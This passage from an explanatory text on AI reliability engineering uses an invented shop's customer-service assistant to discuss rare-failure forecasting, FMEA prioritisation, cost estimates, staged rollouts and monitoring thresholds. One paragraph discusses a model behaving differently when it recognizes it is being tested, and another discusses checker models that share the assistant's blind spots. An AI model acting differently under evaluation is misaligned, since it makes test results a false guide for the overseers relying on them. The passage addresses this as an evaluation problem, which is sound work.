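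Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result supports a lower failure rate. The safety benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. Completing 520 runs without a failure is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so that result is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Benchmarks of ordinary size are therefore nearly useless for measuring rare failures, though they are useful for common ones.

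Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more out of a small test. They estimate the probability $p$ that each query produces the unwanted output, even if the model usually answers it safely. They convert this to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

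Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a tenfold error could mean ten unauthorized refunds a month instead of one. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and a forecast based on ten queries can change a lot with a different sample.

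A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Kaur points out that more tests of the same kind then add little, because the change in behavior affects all the answers at once. A conversation with "Test Customer" about order 12345 is easy to recognize as a test. Larkfield can make its tests less obvious by using real conversations with realistic substitutes for names and addresses. It can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in the first weeks of real use. A gap would show that the test rate is a poor guide, but it wouldn't prove that the model had recognized the tests, since customers may ask harder questions.

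### From a failure rate to customers affected

Larkfield's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, and 5% of them involve the return deadline. The assistant fails in 2% of those, and 40% of the failures escape detection. The number of undetected failures a day is

$$20{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.40 = 8$$

With the old policy sentence and its 31% failure rate, the same calculation gives 124.

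The shop's script misses failures because it only checks recorded decisions. A customer who hears the wrong deadline may give up before the assistant records a decision, and may never complain. To estimate the 40%, staff have to read conversations that nobody has flagged. At a 2% failure rate, they would need to read about 2,500 deadline conversations to find 50 failures.

None of the inputs is exact. These are plausible ranges for the invented shop:

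| Input | Estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about the deadline | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% | 20 in a random sample of 400 |
| Failure rate among them | 2% | 1% to 4% | 1,000 runs, but only 100 different messages |
| Failures that escape detection | 40% | 28% to 54% | 20 of 50 failures found by reading conversations |

Multiplying all the low values gives 2 undetected failures a day, and multiplying all the high ones gives 33. The three estimates are unlikely to all be off in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, the range is about 3 to 19. The failure rate contributes most of the uncertainty, so testing more deadline messages would narrow the range more than improving either other estimate.

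If each undetected failure costs a customer $60, eight failures a day cost customers $480 a day, with a range of roughly $200 to $1,150. Pan and colleagues similarly express risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, but warn that severity in agents often has a long tail, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. An average from a few dozen cases may therefore include none of the worst failures. If Larkfield's agent emailed one customer's address to another once a year, the average would barely change, so the shop should list that failure separately.

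Using a model to check the assistant's replies may help less than expected if the checker runs on the same model and reads the same prompt, because it may well make the same mistakes. If the checker misses 40% of failures, whether or not the earlier controls caught them, the eight undetected failures fall to about three. If it misses 90% of the failures that the earlier controls missed, about seven remain. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

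### Failure mode and effects analysis

Larkfield has other entries in its catalogue and can't fix everything at once. Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to set priorities. The method dates from 1949 and came to the car industry through Ford in the 1970s, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. A team with different kinds of expertise lists the ways each part of a product or process can fail, with the causes, the effects and the controls already in place. It then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

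- Severity ($S$): how bad the effect is
- Occurrence ($O$): how often the cause arises
- Detection ($D$): how hard the failure is to catch, with 10 the hardest

The traditional method multiplies them into a risk priority number, $S \times O \times D$, and the team works down from the highest.

The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. On a scale where an occurrence of 4 means one case in 10,000 and 8 means one in 50, doubling the score makes the failure 200 times as frequent. Multiplying the scores also hides differences between risks, since 24 combinations give a product of 120. Barsalou compares two of them, one with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, and the other with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10. At Larkfield, the first might be telling a customer that a lamp with damaged wiring is safe to use, and the second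 might be a slightly stiff greeting.

In their joint 2019 handbook, the American and German car industry associations replaced the product of the scores with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low action priority. Severity counts most and detection least, so the wiring advice gets a high priority and the greeting a low one. When the priority is high, the team must either improve something or record why the existing controls are enough. Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*, argue that the three levels give clearer guidance than a single number.

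The change won't necessarily save work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that acting on every combination rated high or medium priority required about as many actions as acting on every one whose scores multiplied to 100 or more. The table also can't correct a bad guess about how often something happens. Larkfield has better information than a guess for the lamp failure, because it has measured the failure rate and estimated how much escapes detection. It would do better to use those figures there and use scores only for failures it hasn't measured.

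Published uses of FMEA on language-model applications are few and small. In *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, Faught, Klages and colleagues had six medical physicists list what could go wrong if a model advised their group on policies and guidelines. Of the 22 failures they listed, 11 were each identified by only one physicist, and all six identified just one, the model's limited ability to handle updated policies. A developer working alone would probably have produced a much shorter list. Fourteen of the 22 failures had a risk priority number of at least 125, the level at which the profession's guidance suggests more attention.

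Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, went further and applied their scheme to actual outputs. Eight experts defined 14 kinds of failure, and reviewers looked for them in 36 hospital discharge summaries written by GPT-OSS 120B. Agreement improved between the first and second rounds and ended up good for severity and detectability, which is encouraging because raters agreed poorly on severity in Calboreanu's study of prompt defects. But the summaries covered only four patients. Even if all 36 were independent, a failure that never appeared could still affect 8% of summaries.

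*Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify three possible failures before testing a model that explains heart scans to patients. One was that the model would invent clinical implications. During testing, the model wrongly inferred from one scan that the patient had received a pacemaker.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used severity levels adapted from FMEA to sort alerts from an agent system that audits financial documents. Most of them work for one company, Reins AI. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, the rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automatic tracking. This reduction in human review is less useful than it looks, because the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, and the findings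 sent to people may not include those errors.

All four studies assessed whole applications, so they don't show how much a particular prompt contributed. Pan and colleagues come closer with a version that doesn't use scores. Their table lists fragile prompts as a cause of brittle behavior, a large change in output when the prompt is paraphrased as the warning sign, and checks on the output format among the controls. Barsalou notes that FMEA also has trouble with failures that need several causes at once. Many prompt-induced failures are of that kind.

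### Releasing the change

Prompt 8 has passed its tests, but the paired comparison did not rule out a drop of up to 2.5 points. Larkfield can limit any damage by giving the new prompt to a small, random share of customers first. Each customer should stay with one version, because switching halfway through a dispute would mix the two. For changes that might make Claude Code less capable, Anthropic has committed to gradual rollouts, a broader set of evaluations, and a waiting period it calls a soak.

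A small release limits harm, but it is slow to reveal a small problem. Suppose prompt 8 doubles the failure rate on deadline questions from 2% to 4%, and the shop's controls still miss 40% of failures. The table gives the time needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change:

| Share of customers with prompt 8 | Deadline conversations a day with prompt 8 | Time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
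| 1% | 10 | About 130 days |
| 10% | 100 | About 14 days |
| 50% | 500 | About 4 days |

A return to the original 31% failure rate would be obvious much sooner. Even at 1% of customers, it would produce about three failures a day, compared with one every five days with prompt 7. A sensible plan is to spend a few days at 1% to catch large increases in failures, then move to 10% or more to look for smaller changes.

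If the developers check the figures every day and stop at the first significant difference, they will raise false alarms far more often than 5% of the time. Kotawala describes tests that remain valid however often the developers check, but the threshold is about twice as high. A simpler solution is to fix the date of the comparison in advance.

Once every customer has prompt 8, the shop no longer has a comparison group and has to watch for changes over time. Complaint totals can mislead if the number of customers also changes. Pan and colleagues show this with road tests of self-driving cars, where ranking companies by the number of times their cars left autonomous mode gave a different order from ranking them by the rate per mile. Larkfield should therefore divide its failures by the number of deadline conversations.

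Failures are also likely to come in bunches, for example after a sale. In the road-test data, the variance of the monthly counts was up to three times what it would be if the events were independent. With an average of 12 detected failures a day, an alarm two standard deviations above the average should be set at 19 if the failures are independent, but at 24 if their variance is three times as large.

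No such threshold makes sense for the most serious failures. If the assistant issues even one $450 refund without approval, Larkfield should go back to prompt 7 the same day and investigate afterwards. To do that, Larkfield must keep the old prompt and the tool descriptions and harness version used with it.
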